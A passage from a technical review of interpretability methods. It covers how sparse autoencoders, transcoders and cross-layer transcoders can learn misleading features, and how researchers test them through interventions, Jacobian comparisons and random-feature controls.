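*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) showed that if L0, the chosen number of active features, is too low, the correct features are no longer the best solution to the training problem. Researchers usually assume that any fairly low L0 is acceptable and only trades accuracy for sparsity. With real activations, they have to choose L0 without knowing how many features are active.

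Their main toy model had 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions. On average 11 were active, and some tended to occur together. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all 50 exactly. An SAE with an L0 of 5 learned only mixtures of several true features. Its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the 50 correct features and the same L0.

An example from their proof shows why. It has two features, with directions f₁ and f₂. The first is active alone on 40 per cent of inputs, both are active together on another 40 per cent, and neither is active on the rest. Each has strength 1 when active, and the SAE may use only one of its own features per input. A correct SAE feature has direction f₁, while a mixed one has direction 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂, rescaled to length 1. The SAE's other feature has direction f₂ in both cases.

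| Active features | Probability | Squared error, correct feature | Squared error, mixed feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.4 | 0 | 0.308 |
| Both | 0.4 | 1 | 0.077 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.154 |

The correct feature reconstructs the input perfectly when f₁ appears alone but misses f₂ when both are present. The mixed feature is slightly wrong every time, but its overall error is lower. In this example, an SAE could reach zero error by using one feature for f₁ and the other for the combination f₁ + f₂, with no feature for f₂ alone.

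The pressure exists for any number of features. Suppose an SAE starts with the correct directions, and its feature i then turns slightly towards the true feature j, so that it writes f_i + εf_j (again rescaled to length 1). Let A be the event that both true features are active, with strengths m_i and m_j, but the limit allows the SAE to use only feature i. The slope of the average loss at ε = 0 is

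$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}\big[m_i m_j \mid A\big]$$

This is negative whenever A can happen, so training will move the SAE away from the correct answer even if it starts there. In an experiment with five features and a true L0 of 2, lowering the SAE's L0 to 1.8 was enough to cause this.

The proof covers an SAE without bias terms and implies that features will mix even if they are statistically independent. In the experiments, uncorrelated features did not mix, probably because a bias can supply the average contribution of the features left out. Positively correlated features mixed as the proof predicts. With negatively correlated features, each SAE feature included a negative component of the other, so a feature for French poetry might subtract a little of the direction for Harry Potter. That negative direction may not correspond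 to any concept, which could cause problems when someone uses the feature to steer a model.

These results undermine the common practice of comparing SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the lower curve. When L0 is below its true value, a training method that found exactly the right features would rank worse on this comparison.

Setting L0 too high also produced mixtures, but many features remained correct, and lowering L0 to the right value during training repaired the rest. Raising L0 did not fully repair an SAE that had started with L0 too low. JumpReLU SAEs were less sensitive to tuning, because they settled near the true L0 across a wide range of sparsity penalties.

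For real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing L0 by the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of SAE features. If many SAE features contain a bit of the same true feature, they point in more similar directions. In the toy model, the average similarity was lowest at the true L0. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the method gave an L0 of about 200 to 250, close to where SAEs did best at probing. Most openly available SAEs have an L0 below 100.

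The two measures agree, so it is plausible that many published SAEs are too sparse. But the curve is nearly flat over a wide range in some layers, so the method is better at ruling out L0 values that are far too low than at finding the best one. At the same L0, some SAE features seemed to be active too often and others too rarely, so there may be no single right value.

### A memorised data point

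An SAE with mixed features misdescribes an activation. A transcoder can also describe a calculation that the network doesn't perform, as Olah showed with a one-layer network that computes absolute values. For each entry of its input,

$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

The network handles each entry separately, using one neuron for positive values and one for negative values. A transcoder trained on random inputs, where each entry is either 0 or a number between −1 and 1, learned almost exactly these neurons as its features.

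Olah then made one particular input appear repeatedly in the transcoder's training data:

$$p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$$

The network itself stayed the same and had no special treatment for p. But when p made up 5 per cent of the data, the transcoder learned a new feature for it, which adds the following to the output:

$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b)$$

Suppose λ is 2 and b is 5. The dot product p · x is the sum of the first three entries, so the feature is active only when that sum is above 2.5. At x = p the sum is 3, so the feature has strength 1 and writes the correct output (1, 1, 1). The feature is almost never active on the random inputs. The three ordinary features for these entries had also turned slightly, so they were no longer active at p.

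This lowers the transcoder's penalty on active features because it handles p with one active feature instead of three. The reduction is about two features' worth each time p appears, so the total reduction is proportional to the strength of the penalty multiplied by how often p appears. This fits Olah's finding that the product of sparsity and repetition determines whether such features form.

(To detect these features automatically, Olah measured how far a feature's output at p points along p itself, and subtracted its largest single entry. An output of (1, 1, 1) scores √3 − 1, or about 0.73, while an ordinary output such as (1, 0, 0) scores zero.)

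A feature like this would be correct if the network had also memorised p. Language models do memorise passages that appear many times in their training text, such as software licences. A transcoder trained on similar text may have a feature for such a passage because the model has one, or only because the feature lets the transcoder use fewer active features. Reconstruction error can be low in either case.

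### Matching derivatives

The network and the transcoder give the same output at p but respond differently to small changes. If the first entry rises by 0.01, the network's first output rises by 0.01 and nothing else changes. In the illustration with λ = 2, the transcoder's first three outputs all rise by 0.02. For these three entries, the Jacobians at p are

$$J_{\text{network}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{transcoder}}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2&2\\2&2&2\\2&2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

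The off-diagonal entries would lead a reader to think that the network produces its first output partly because of the second and third inputs.

Olah argues that the Jacobian is a good record of a single layer's mechanism. In a ReLU layer, it is a sum of terms, one for each active neuron, that combine the neuron's input weights with its output weights. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the sum, and neither does doubling a neuron's input weights while halving its output weights, so the Jacobian leaves out differences that don't affect the calculation.

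Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between the two matrices to the training loss. Computing whole matrices for a large layer would be very expensive, but the same quantity is an average over random vectors v:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2 = K\,\mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}v-J_{\text{TC}}v\|_2^2$$

The constant K depends on how the vectors are drawn. Each random vector requires only the change in the output along one direction, which takes little compute. In the absolute-value model, this method removed the false feature, but the features for the three entries of p remained slightly rotated.

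The method has two weaknesses that are likely to matter more in a real model. The first is that a transcoder can adjust its Jacobian without changing how it computes the output. For example, a feature's strength might be ReLU(100x₁ − 99.99), which is only 0.01 at x₁ = 1. The feature then barely affects the output there and adds little to a penalty based on strength, but its slope of 100 can cancel an unwanted entry in the Jacobian. Olah found that a tanh penalty, like the one used for CLTs, helps considerably.

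The other is superposition. If an MLP layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian will contain one strong response from the active feature and nine weaker ones that are side effects of sharing neurons. A transcoder with a single clean feature should not reproduce those nine. Some mismatch is therefore desirable, but nobody yet knows how much, so imperfect matches like those Shabalin and Piotrowski measured in real transcoders are hard to interpret.

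### A two-step circuit that becomes one step

The false feature in Olah's model replaces the calculation of a single layer. A CLT can also skip a layer, because its features can write to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) demonstrates this with a network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d.

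The inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false. The researchers set the weights by hand. The first layer has four neurons:

$$\begin{aligned} e&=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f&=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\ g&=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h&=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1) \end{aligned}$$

The second layer has one neuron, which reads those four results:

$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream. The following calculation uses one input that makes the expression true.

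| Stage | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Input | a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = 1 |
| First layer, left pair | e = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, f = ReLU(−1 − 1 − 1) = 0 |
| First layer, right pair | g = ReLU(−1 − 1 − 1) = 0, h = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 |
| Second layer | i = ReLU(1 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1) = 1 |

If c were 1 instead, the right pair would match, h would be 0, and i would be ReLU(1 − 1) = 0.

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on the 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly using only eight first-layer features and no second-layer features. Four of the eight correspond to the four inputs that make the expression true. For the input in the table, one of these four detects the whole combination of a, b, c and d, writes e and h to the output of the first layer, and writes i directly to the output of the second. The other four features detect a matching pair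 and cancel the values that should be zero.

The CLT is therefore a lookup table. A simplified formula for the final value shows why one step is enough:

$$\begin{aligned} i = {}&\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3)\\ &+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a+c-d-3)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-c+d-3) \end{aligned}$$

Each term is 1 for one of the four true inputs and 0 for the other fifteen. In the example, the second term is ReLU(4 − 3) = 1.

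PLTs trained on the same network kept the second step. Their second-layer features read only e, f, g and h, and were active only when the expression was true. A PLT has to use a second-layer feature to produce i, because its first-layer features can't write to the second layer's output. But that feature could have learned the same lookup table from a, b, c and d, which are still in the residual stream, instead of reading the intermediate results, so PLTs might not keep the second step in other networks.

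New inputs wouldn't necessarily reveal the difference. The simplified formula agrees with the network on the 16 training inputs and on every other input with values between −1 and 1. They disagree only further out. When a is 1.5, b is −1.5, and c and d are 0, the network gives 1 and the formula gives 0. (The trained CLT has other weights and may depart from the network sooner.)

Intervening on e reveals the difference between the network and the CLT. If a researcher sets e to zero after the first layer has run, the network's answer in the example changes from 1 to 0, but the CLT's answer stays at 1 because its first-layer feature has already written that answer.

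### Why writing to more layers costs little

The shortcut follows from the CLT's sparsity penalty. For a feature of strength a_i, the penalty is tanh(c‖W_dec,i‖a_i), where c is a constant and W_dec,i joins the vectors the feature writes to each layer into one long vector. If a feature writes to one layer and c‖W_dec,i‖a_i is 3, its penalty is 0.995. If it also writes an equally long vector to a second layer, the joined vector becomes √2 times as long and the penalty rises to 0.9996. Activating a separate feature in the second layer would instead add another 0.995.

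Extra decoder vectors therefore add almost nothing to the penalty for a feature that is already active. Even without the tanh function, writing to N layers incurs only √N times the penalty of writing to one, while using N separate features would incur N times the penalty. If one early feature can predict the results of two layers, using it incurs a smaller penalty than using a separate feature for each layer, whether or not the model computes the second result from the first.

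CLTs have this freedom because several layers in a row may strengthen the same feature, and merging their contributions gives a shorter description that is still accurate. In the Boolean network, however, the first layer writes values in their own directions, and the second layer needs those values to compute something new. The training loss has no term that distinguishes the two cases. This may also explain the Copenhagen example, in which a CLT omitted an interaction that the PLTs had shown.

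The researchers propose basing the penalty on the sum of the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, so that writing to N layers counts N times as much. This would remove the advantage that features writing to many layers get when the vectors are joined before their length is measured, but probably not the effect of the tanh function. The tanh function is almost flat at an input of 3, so doubling the input to 6 would raise the penalty by only half a per cent. Another proposal is to let features write only a few layers ahead, which would prevent the longest shortcuts but also break up some features that really do persist across layers.

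Lookup tables become impractical as the task grows. With n pairs instead of two, a two-step network needs 2n + 1 neurons, but a table of all the true combinations needs 2ⁿ entries. For ten pairs, the network needs 21 neurons and the table needs 1,024 entries. The CLT in the experiment had twice as many first-layer features as there were inputs, so it had ample room for a table. A CLT for a language model can't store every possible combination, but it benefits from storing just those that are common in its training text, as with Olah's repeated point. Measurements on GPT-2 and Gemma suggest that CLTs for these models also rely heavily on their earliest layers.

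### Were the toy settings chosen to fail?

Olah's toy model and the Boolean network were built to be the simplest cases in which a substitute would fail. Experiments on them prove that a substitute can have a low error and still compute differently from the original, but they can't show how often this happens. A substitute for a real MLP layer has to match far more inputs and outputs, which may rule out many of the alternative mechanisms that are possible in a toy model.

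In other ways, toy models are easier than real ones. When SAEs do badly on language models, a common response is that the models may not represent concepts exactly as directions. In the artificial data, every concept is a direction by construction, and SAEs still fail. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, extended this argument to a much larger test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The features have uneven frequencies, correlations and a hierarchy, in which, for example, a feature for "golden retriever" could be active only when "dog" is. (Chanin later used the same data to check SAEBench.)

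No design recovered the features perfectly. The researchers treated each SAE feature as a detector for the true feature it matched best, and scored it with F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses and is at most 1. The best SAEs reached about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97. Training with labels is a large advantage, but the classifiers' score shows that the activations contained the information needed to detect the features more accurately than the SAEs did.

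Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active features one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but were poor at finding the true features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the true features less well, apparently because they used the accidental overlaps between features to improve the reconstruction.

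Several of this test's results resemble what researchers see in language models, such as Matryoshka SAEs doing well on most measures despite weaker reconstruction. The test was also not designed around one failure. But its data lack any structure that nobody has thought to include, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't know which frequencies or correlations would be realistic. Their SAEs also had only 4,096 features, too few to learn every feature in the data. The researchers defend this choice by arguing that SAEs for language models are probably too small as well.

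The ranking of designs is much less reliable than the general finding. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on this data, and Matryoshka came last, with an average similarity of 0.31 to the true features when 20 features were active. TopK came first with 0.64, which rose to 0.83 when 100 could be active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka best, though they did not test TopK. The two teams used different training settings and slightly different measures of recovery, and either could explain the reversal. A claim that one design finds the true features and another doesn't should therefore carry little weight until it holds under different settings.

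The four failures also differ in how easily researchers could avoid them. Setting L0 correctly removes the mixed features caused by a low L0, at least if the SAE is large enough, but researchers still have to find the correct value. Olah's false feature requires both repeated data and a sparsity penalty, and removing duplicates from the training text should make it rarer. The Boolean shortcut comes from the CLT's architecture and loss together, and better tuning of the same loss is unlikely to remove it. The failure to learn rare features has no obvious remedy, because learning them would barely reduce the reconstruction error.

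A substitute may sometimes fail to recover the true features because the activations don't contain enough information. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that, under certain assumptions, SAEs fully recover the true features only if those features are extremely sparse. In one of their examples, two features with strengths 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions along the same dimension, so the activation contains only the difference, 0.2. An SAE with exactly the right directions assigns them strengths of 0.2 and 0, and rebuilds the activation perfectly. Those strengths are wrong, but no method could recover the right ones from this activation alone. The network's later layers would receive the same 0.2, so the SAE's description may be good enough to explain what they do.

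The most encouraging result for transcoders comes from *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which compares them with SAEs on a model where the directions that the MLP writes are known. The transcoder's features had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true directions, against 0.47 for the SAE's, and the transcoder did better across several designs and levels of sparsity. It also had lower error, although it had to predict the MLP's output from its input, a harder task than the SAE's, which received that output directly. The paper suggests that having to reproduce a whole function makes a transcoder less likely to learn convenient but wrong features. But a cosine similarity of 0.71 still corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, even though the transcoder's error was only 1 per cent.

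## Interventions and derivatives in trained models

In trained language models, where nobody knows the true features, researchers test a substitute by intervention. They use the substitute to predict the effect of a change to the original model, then make the change and compare the result with the prediction.

### The Dallas prompt

The best-known example uses the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas promote features for Texas, which help promote features for saying "Austin". If the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, replacing the Texas features with California ones should produce California's capital. Researchers at Anthropic made this replacement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

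Training the transcoder could not have guaranteed this result. The transcoder learned only to reproduce MLP outputs on ordinary text, without exchanged features, and the model's own later layers produced "Sacramento" from the California features.

The effects on intermediate features are less independent. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed during their interventions. The input to a feature t, before its threshold, is then a weighted sum over the features and other nodes that come before it:

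$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here a_s is the strength of node s. The weight w depends only on the direction that s writes, the direction that t reads, and the fixed attention patterns. If a researcher lowers a_s by 1, the node's direct contribution to h_t falls by w, whatever the model's MLP layers do. As Ameisen and colleagues admit, an intervention is therefore "nearly forced" to confirm a direct connection. Suppressing the Dallas features will almost inevitably weaken Texas features that read from them directly. The informative result is whether the effect then reaches "Austin".

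The exchange shows that the later layers can use a representation of a state to find a capital, but it doesn't rule out that the model also has a direct association between Dallas and Austin. To find out how much the model relies on Texas, a researcher has to suppress the Texas features without adding anything in their place and see how far "Austin" falls in the model's predictions.

### A coarse test

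Intervening on a CLT feature can count part of its effect twice, because the feature writes to many layers. Suppose a feature writes to the outputs of layers 2 and 3, and layer 3's output in the original model depends partly on what layer 2 wrote. Adding the feature's vectors at both layers would then change layer 3's output once through the added vector and again through layer 3's response to the change at layer 2. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the altered MLP outputs in advance for a range of layers and holding them fixed. Only the MLP layers after that range respond to the intervention.

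The experimenter chooses where the range ends, and Ameisen and colleagues typically chose the layer that gave the largest effect. They tended to change whole groups of related features at once, then check whether other groups and the output changed in the expected direction. They describe this as very coarse validation, since the graph makes a prediction for every feature at every layer.

Choosing the best layer makes a convincing effect more likely, even for irrelevant features. Suppose an irrelevant group of features had a 10 per cent chance of producing a convincing effect at any one layer. With ten independent layers, it would produce one in at least one layer 65 per cent of the time. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a fair control would still need the best result from the same choice of layers.

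Researchers can also adjust the strength of an intervention. Setting features to zero often changed the output too little, so Ameisen and colleagues usually set them to a negative multiple of their original strength. In one example, their 18-layer research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Reversing the feature for an A as the second letter had only a minor effect on the answer, and the effect became clear only when they made the reversal five times as strong. They suspect that such features play the roles shown in the graph but capture only part of the mechanism.

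For the problem "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly predicted which path an intervention would change, but it did not give a reliable rule for the new answer. The graph has one path for the last digit of the answer and others for its approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91. Replacing the suppressed digit with a copy of the other digit would explain the first answer, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but would give 92 for the second, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

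### Agreement across whole graphs

Case studies can't show how often such predictions fail, so Ameisen and colleagues also compared predicted and measured effects systematically. They describe the graph by a matrix A, in which each entry is the share of one node's input that comes directly from another, ignoring signs. Multiplying A by itself gives the influence along two-step paths, and the total over paths of every length is

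$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

For example, suppose feature A directly supplies 10 per cent of the input to feature C. A also supplies half the input to feature B, which supplies 40 per cent of the input to C. A's total influence on C is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.3.

On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and recorded how much each later feature changed. Predicted influence and measured change had a Spearman correlation of 0.72. This measure compares rankings, and would be 1 if a larger predicted influence always went with a larger change and 0 if the two rankings were unrelated. Total influence predicted the effect on the model's output better than direct connections alone, and both predicted it better than the feature's strength did.

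A correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that the graphs pick out features that matter. But it includes the direct effects that were nearly certain to appear, and it ignores signs, so a feature that excites another when the graph predicts inhibition can still count as a success. Because it compares only rankings, it also doesn't show whether the predicted effects are the right size.

In a more demanding test, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way and compared what happened in every later layer. One layer after the perturbation, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If c is the cosine similarity, r is the length of the replacement's change relative to the original's, and the error is relative to the squared length of the original's change, then

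$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc$$

With c = 0.8 and r = 1, this gives 0.4. The two figures are therefore consistent with a predicted change that has the right length but points about 37 degrees away from the true change. Predicting no change would give an error of 1.

The disagreement grew quickly over later layers. The direction of the change gradually became less accurate, and its length became badly wrong. If r rose to 3 and c stayed at 0.8, for example, the error would be 5.2, much worse than predicting no change. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen scaling factors cause the growing disagreement. When a perturbation makes the original model's residual stream longer, its normalisation steps divide by a larger number, which limits the effect on the next layer, whereas the local replacement model keeps dividing by the old number.

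Larger dictionaries matched direction slightly less well and length considerably less well, even though they had lower reconstruction errors and their full replacement models agreed with the original model more often. On this evidence, making a CLT larger improves its substitution scores without making it respond to changes more like the model does. PLTs had broadly similar cosine similarities. Their error was smaller one layer after the perturbation, but with the largest dictionaries it accumulated slightly faster.

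As Ameisen and colleagues point out, these results are hard to reconcile with the success of the case studies. The case studies probably succeed partly because they are a much less demanding test. Changing a large group of features at a well-chosen layer can push the output in the right direction even if a detailed prediction of every later activation would be wrong. According to Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features and graphs, several other groups have since built their own versions of the method and reproduced many of the original findings, though some pieces were missing or impossible to interpret. The findings are therefore unlikely to depend on one team's code, but the other versions use the same approach and could share its errors.

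### Random features as a control

If changing almost any set of features had the same effect, a successful intervention would be little evidence about the chosen features. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested this with the Dallas prompt and thousands of similar exchanges. They used Gemma 2 2B and a public CLT with about 2.5 million features.

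Their method groups features automatically, using their activity on a few extra prompts about the same concepts. One feature was active on "is" in the Dallas prompt, so it could have been a detector for that word. On the other prompts it was active on "is", "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so they labelled it as a feature for saying "capital". To change an answer from one state's capital to another's, they suppressed the first state's groups and amplified the second's. They let attention change in response, so direct effects were less certain to appear than in Ameisen and colleagues' experiments.

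For each exchange, they also tried random sets with the same number of features in each layer, drawn from outside all the labelled groups. Another control used the features with the most influence in the graph, regardless of their labels. The table gives the percentage of exchanges that produced the intended answer.

| Task | Exchanges | Labelled features | Random features | Most influential features |
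|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

Human labels were available only for the Dallas graph. Interventions with the automatic groups changed the model's answer from another state's capital to Austin for 40 of 49 states, and those with the human-labeled groups did so for 38. The most influential features succeeded 6 times, and random features never did.

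A success could come from any combination of city, state and capital features, at any strength tried in a search. The same flexibility applied to the random sets, so it doesn't explain the gap. The labels evidently identify features with specific effects on the answer.

However, the combinations could include features for the new capital. Amplifying features that promote "Austin" may well produce "Austin" whether or not the model normally identifies Texas first. Exchanging only the features for the state is a better test of the two-step account. Birardi and Paulo don't claim to have identified the full mechanism.

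In three of the four tasks, the random sets suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, although they hardly ever produced the intended new one. Large changes to a model's activations can easily spoil an answer. Many interventions on attribution graphs show only that suppressing a group of features makes an answer less likely. Without a matched control, that is much weaker evidence than changing the answer from Austin to Sacramento.

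### Supervised features as an upper reference

Testing random features shows how well an intervention works without any knowledge of the model. It also helps to know how well an intervention could work with good features. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) built a reference for this comparison using the indirect object task, which Sutter and colleagues also used. In this task, GPT-2 small should complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary".

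They described each sentence by three attributes: the name that the model should give, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. Since they wrote the sentences, they could calculate a feature for each value of an attribute from averages. For an activation a, the feature for "Mary" as the answer is

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{answer is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

To change the answer from Mary to Alex, they add u_Alex − u_Mary to the activation. They compare this with inserting the real activation from the same sentence with Alex in place of Mary. Edit accuracy is the share of cases in which both methods lead to the same next token.

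For an SAE, they looked for an equally small edit that changed at most two features. They also measured how much of the reconstruction the edit removed, because an SAE could meet the two-feature limit without representing the names separately. With about 100,000 features, it could have one for every combination of two names and an order. It would then reconstruct each sentence almost perfectly from a single active feature, but changing Mary to Alex would replace the entire representation, including the parts that should have stayed the same.

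The basic ReLU SAEs trained on sentences from the task preserved most of the model's performance in a substitution test, but they were markedly worse than the supervised features for editing. Two later designs, gated and TopK SAEs, came close to the supervised features at editing, especially when the search could use any feature instead of only those whose activity matched the attribute. An SAE with its writing directions frozen at random values did much worse, so the edits depended on something the trained SAE had learned.

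The basic SAEs are substitutes that carry the information the model needs but don't separate it in a way that allows precise changes. The newer designs succeeded, but Makelov and colleagues trained them on the task itself and gave the TopK SAE three active features to match the three attributes. Basic SAEs trained on general text did worse at both preserving performance and editing. The supervised features are also only as good as the chosen attributes. The researchers took these from an existing account of how GPT-2 small does the task, and most behaviours have no such account.

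### Comparing Jacobians

An intervention tests one change at a time, while a Jacobian describes how a layer responds to every small change in its input. In a local replacement model, the error term stays constant, so it doesn't contribute to that response. Olah proposed matching the transcoder's Jacobian to the MLP's during training, but researchers can also compare the two Jacobians to evaluate a trained transcoder.

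Shabalin and Piotrowski did this with a measure from *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues. Jacobian alignment treats each matrix as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine similarity:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum_{ij} J^{\text{MLP}}_{ij}\,J^{\text{TC}}_{ij}}{\|J^{\text{MLP}}\|_F\,\|J^{\text{TC}}\|_F}$$

This is equivalent to changing the input in many random directions and measuring how well the two responses agree on average.

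A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each active feature, made from that feature's reading and writing directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski could therefore calculate the alignment for a subset of the features. They separated "neuron features", which nearly duplicate single neurons, from the rest. They counted a feature as a neuron feature if its reading and writing directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

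(A neuron in these models has two reading directions, because the layer computes its activation by multiplying two numbers, σ(g)u. When g is large and positive, σ(g) is close to g, and the activation is most sensitive to changes along

$$u\,W_{\text{gate}} + g\,W_{\text{up}}$$

where W_gate and W_up are the directions that determine g and u. If g and u have similar sizes, this points along W_up + W_gate when u is positive and along W_up − W_gate when u is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two features, one for positive activations and one for negative.)

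At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder had an alignment of about 0.3 with the MLP. The neuron features alone had the same alignment, while all the other features together had an alignment of only about 0.05. The pattern was similar in the late layers of six transcoders for models with 4 to 27 billion parameters.

They then kept only the most active neurons of the original MLP, as many as the transcoder had active features. This requires no training. In late layers, these neurons matched or beat the transcoder, usually by 0.1 to 0.2.

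The alignment scores look low partly because sparsity limits them. With about 47 features active, a transcoder's Jacobian has a rank of at most 47, while the activations have 2,560 dimensions. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of the MLP's Jacobian in descending order, the best possible alignment for k active features is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}$$

The neurons came fairly close to this limit, so the gap between them and the transcoder is more informative than the gap between 0.3 and 1.

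A score of 0.3 may also be compatible with the 0.8 from the perturbation test, even apart from the difference in models. The residual stream carries a perturbation into the next layer unchanged and adds the MLP's response to it, so two models can agree well after one layer even if their MLP layers respond quite differently. Suppose the perturbation has length 1, and the MLP and the transcoder each respond with a change of length 0.5 at right angles to it. If those two responses have a cosine similarity of only 0.3, the total changes in the residual stream still have a cosine similarity of 0.86.

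### What the success of neurons implies

The comparison gives neurons a built-in advantage. The MLP's Jacobian is a sum of one term per neuron, so keeping some neurons means keeping some of the exact terms. If the terms were at right angles, a set of neurons that contributed a quarter of the Jacobian's squared length would have an alignment of 0.5. Transcoder features that copy neurons share this advantage. A feature that correctly combined many neurons in superposition might not, because it should leave out those neurons' side effects.

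This weakens the case that neurons are the right units for describing the model, but it does little to support the transcoder. If the other features described real computations in the layer, they should have improved the alignment, but they added almost nothing. They may still represent real concepts, but at most of the layers tested there is little sign that they respond to small changes as the MLP does.

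Shabalin and Piotrowski found related differences when they trained transcoders from different random seeds. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in the second run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. In a transcoder with a million features, only about 22,000 had a match, slightly more than twice the number of neurons in the layer (20,480). About half of the 22,000 were neuron features, so neurons don't account for all the matches.

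In their TopK transcoders, neuron features ended training in directions almost unrelated to their random starting directions, while the other features had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with theirs. The other features' limited movement resembles the lazy training that Korznikov and colleagues suspected in SAEs. But it depends on the training method, because most of the active features in a JumpReLU transcoder had moved far from their starting directions.

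When the transcoder's features were initialized at neuron directions, with a little noise, the share whose reading direction had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11 to 92 per cent. Reconstruction was only slightly worse. How closely the features follow the neurons can therefore depend largely on the initialization, and the transcoder's error places few limits on it.

Interventions also provide some evidence. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, in transcoders for that layer, only the features corresponding to these neurons strongly affected addition. Removing these features' contributions reduced accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. But for a prompt about the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three neurons that each respond to several unrelated things, and the transcoder combined neurons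 into features that respond specifically to red. A transcoder can thus make a neuron's role clearer even when its features are built from neurons.

### Why Ameisen and colleagues found the opposite

Ameisen and colleagues' CLTs and PLTs agreed with the model more often than thresholded neurons did, and did substantially better in reconstruction and automated tests of interpretability. The team also favoured transcoders for building graphs. These findings seem at first to contradict the results for Gemma.

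The two teams prepared the neurons differently, which explains part of the difference. Ameisen and colleagues set every neuron below a threshold to zero and made no further correction. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept a fixed number of neurons in each layer, which adjusts for activations that can be ten times larger in late layers than in early ones. Without further correction, their neurons also did badly, and reconstruction in Gemma 3 4B was worse than using the average output. Adding a trained linear map gave the neurons their lead over transcoders on KL divergence, but the Jacobian test used neurons with no learned correction.

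The two teams also disagree less when they measure the same thing. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that transcoders reconstructed activations better than neurons did, and that some had higher replacement scores than neurons at 10 to 100 active features per token. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features in the texts that activated them most strongly, but clearly harder when the sample included weaker activations. Transcoders therefore seem better at reconstructing activations and providing units that are easy to interpret, while neurons follow the MLP's own response more closely.

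Neither set of experiments settles whether transcoders or neurons are better for predicting the effects of interventions. Ameisen and colleagues' perturbation tests compared two kinds of transcoder, CLTs and PLTs. The Jacobian covers only very small changes, which may not push any feature across its threshold. A direct comparison would make the same large changes in the original model, a transcoder-based replacement and a replacement built from neurons.

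### Signs of missing steps in CLTs

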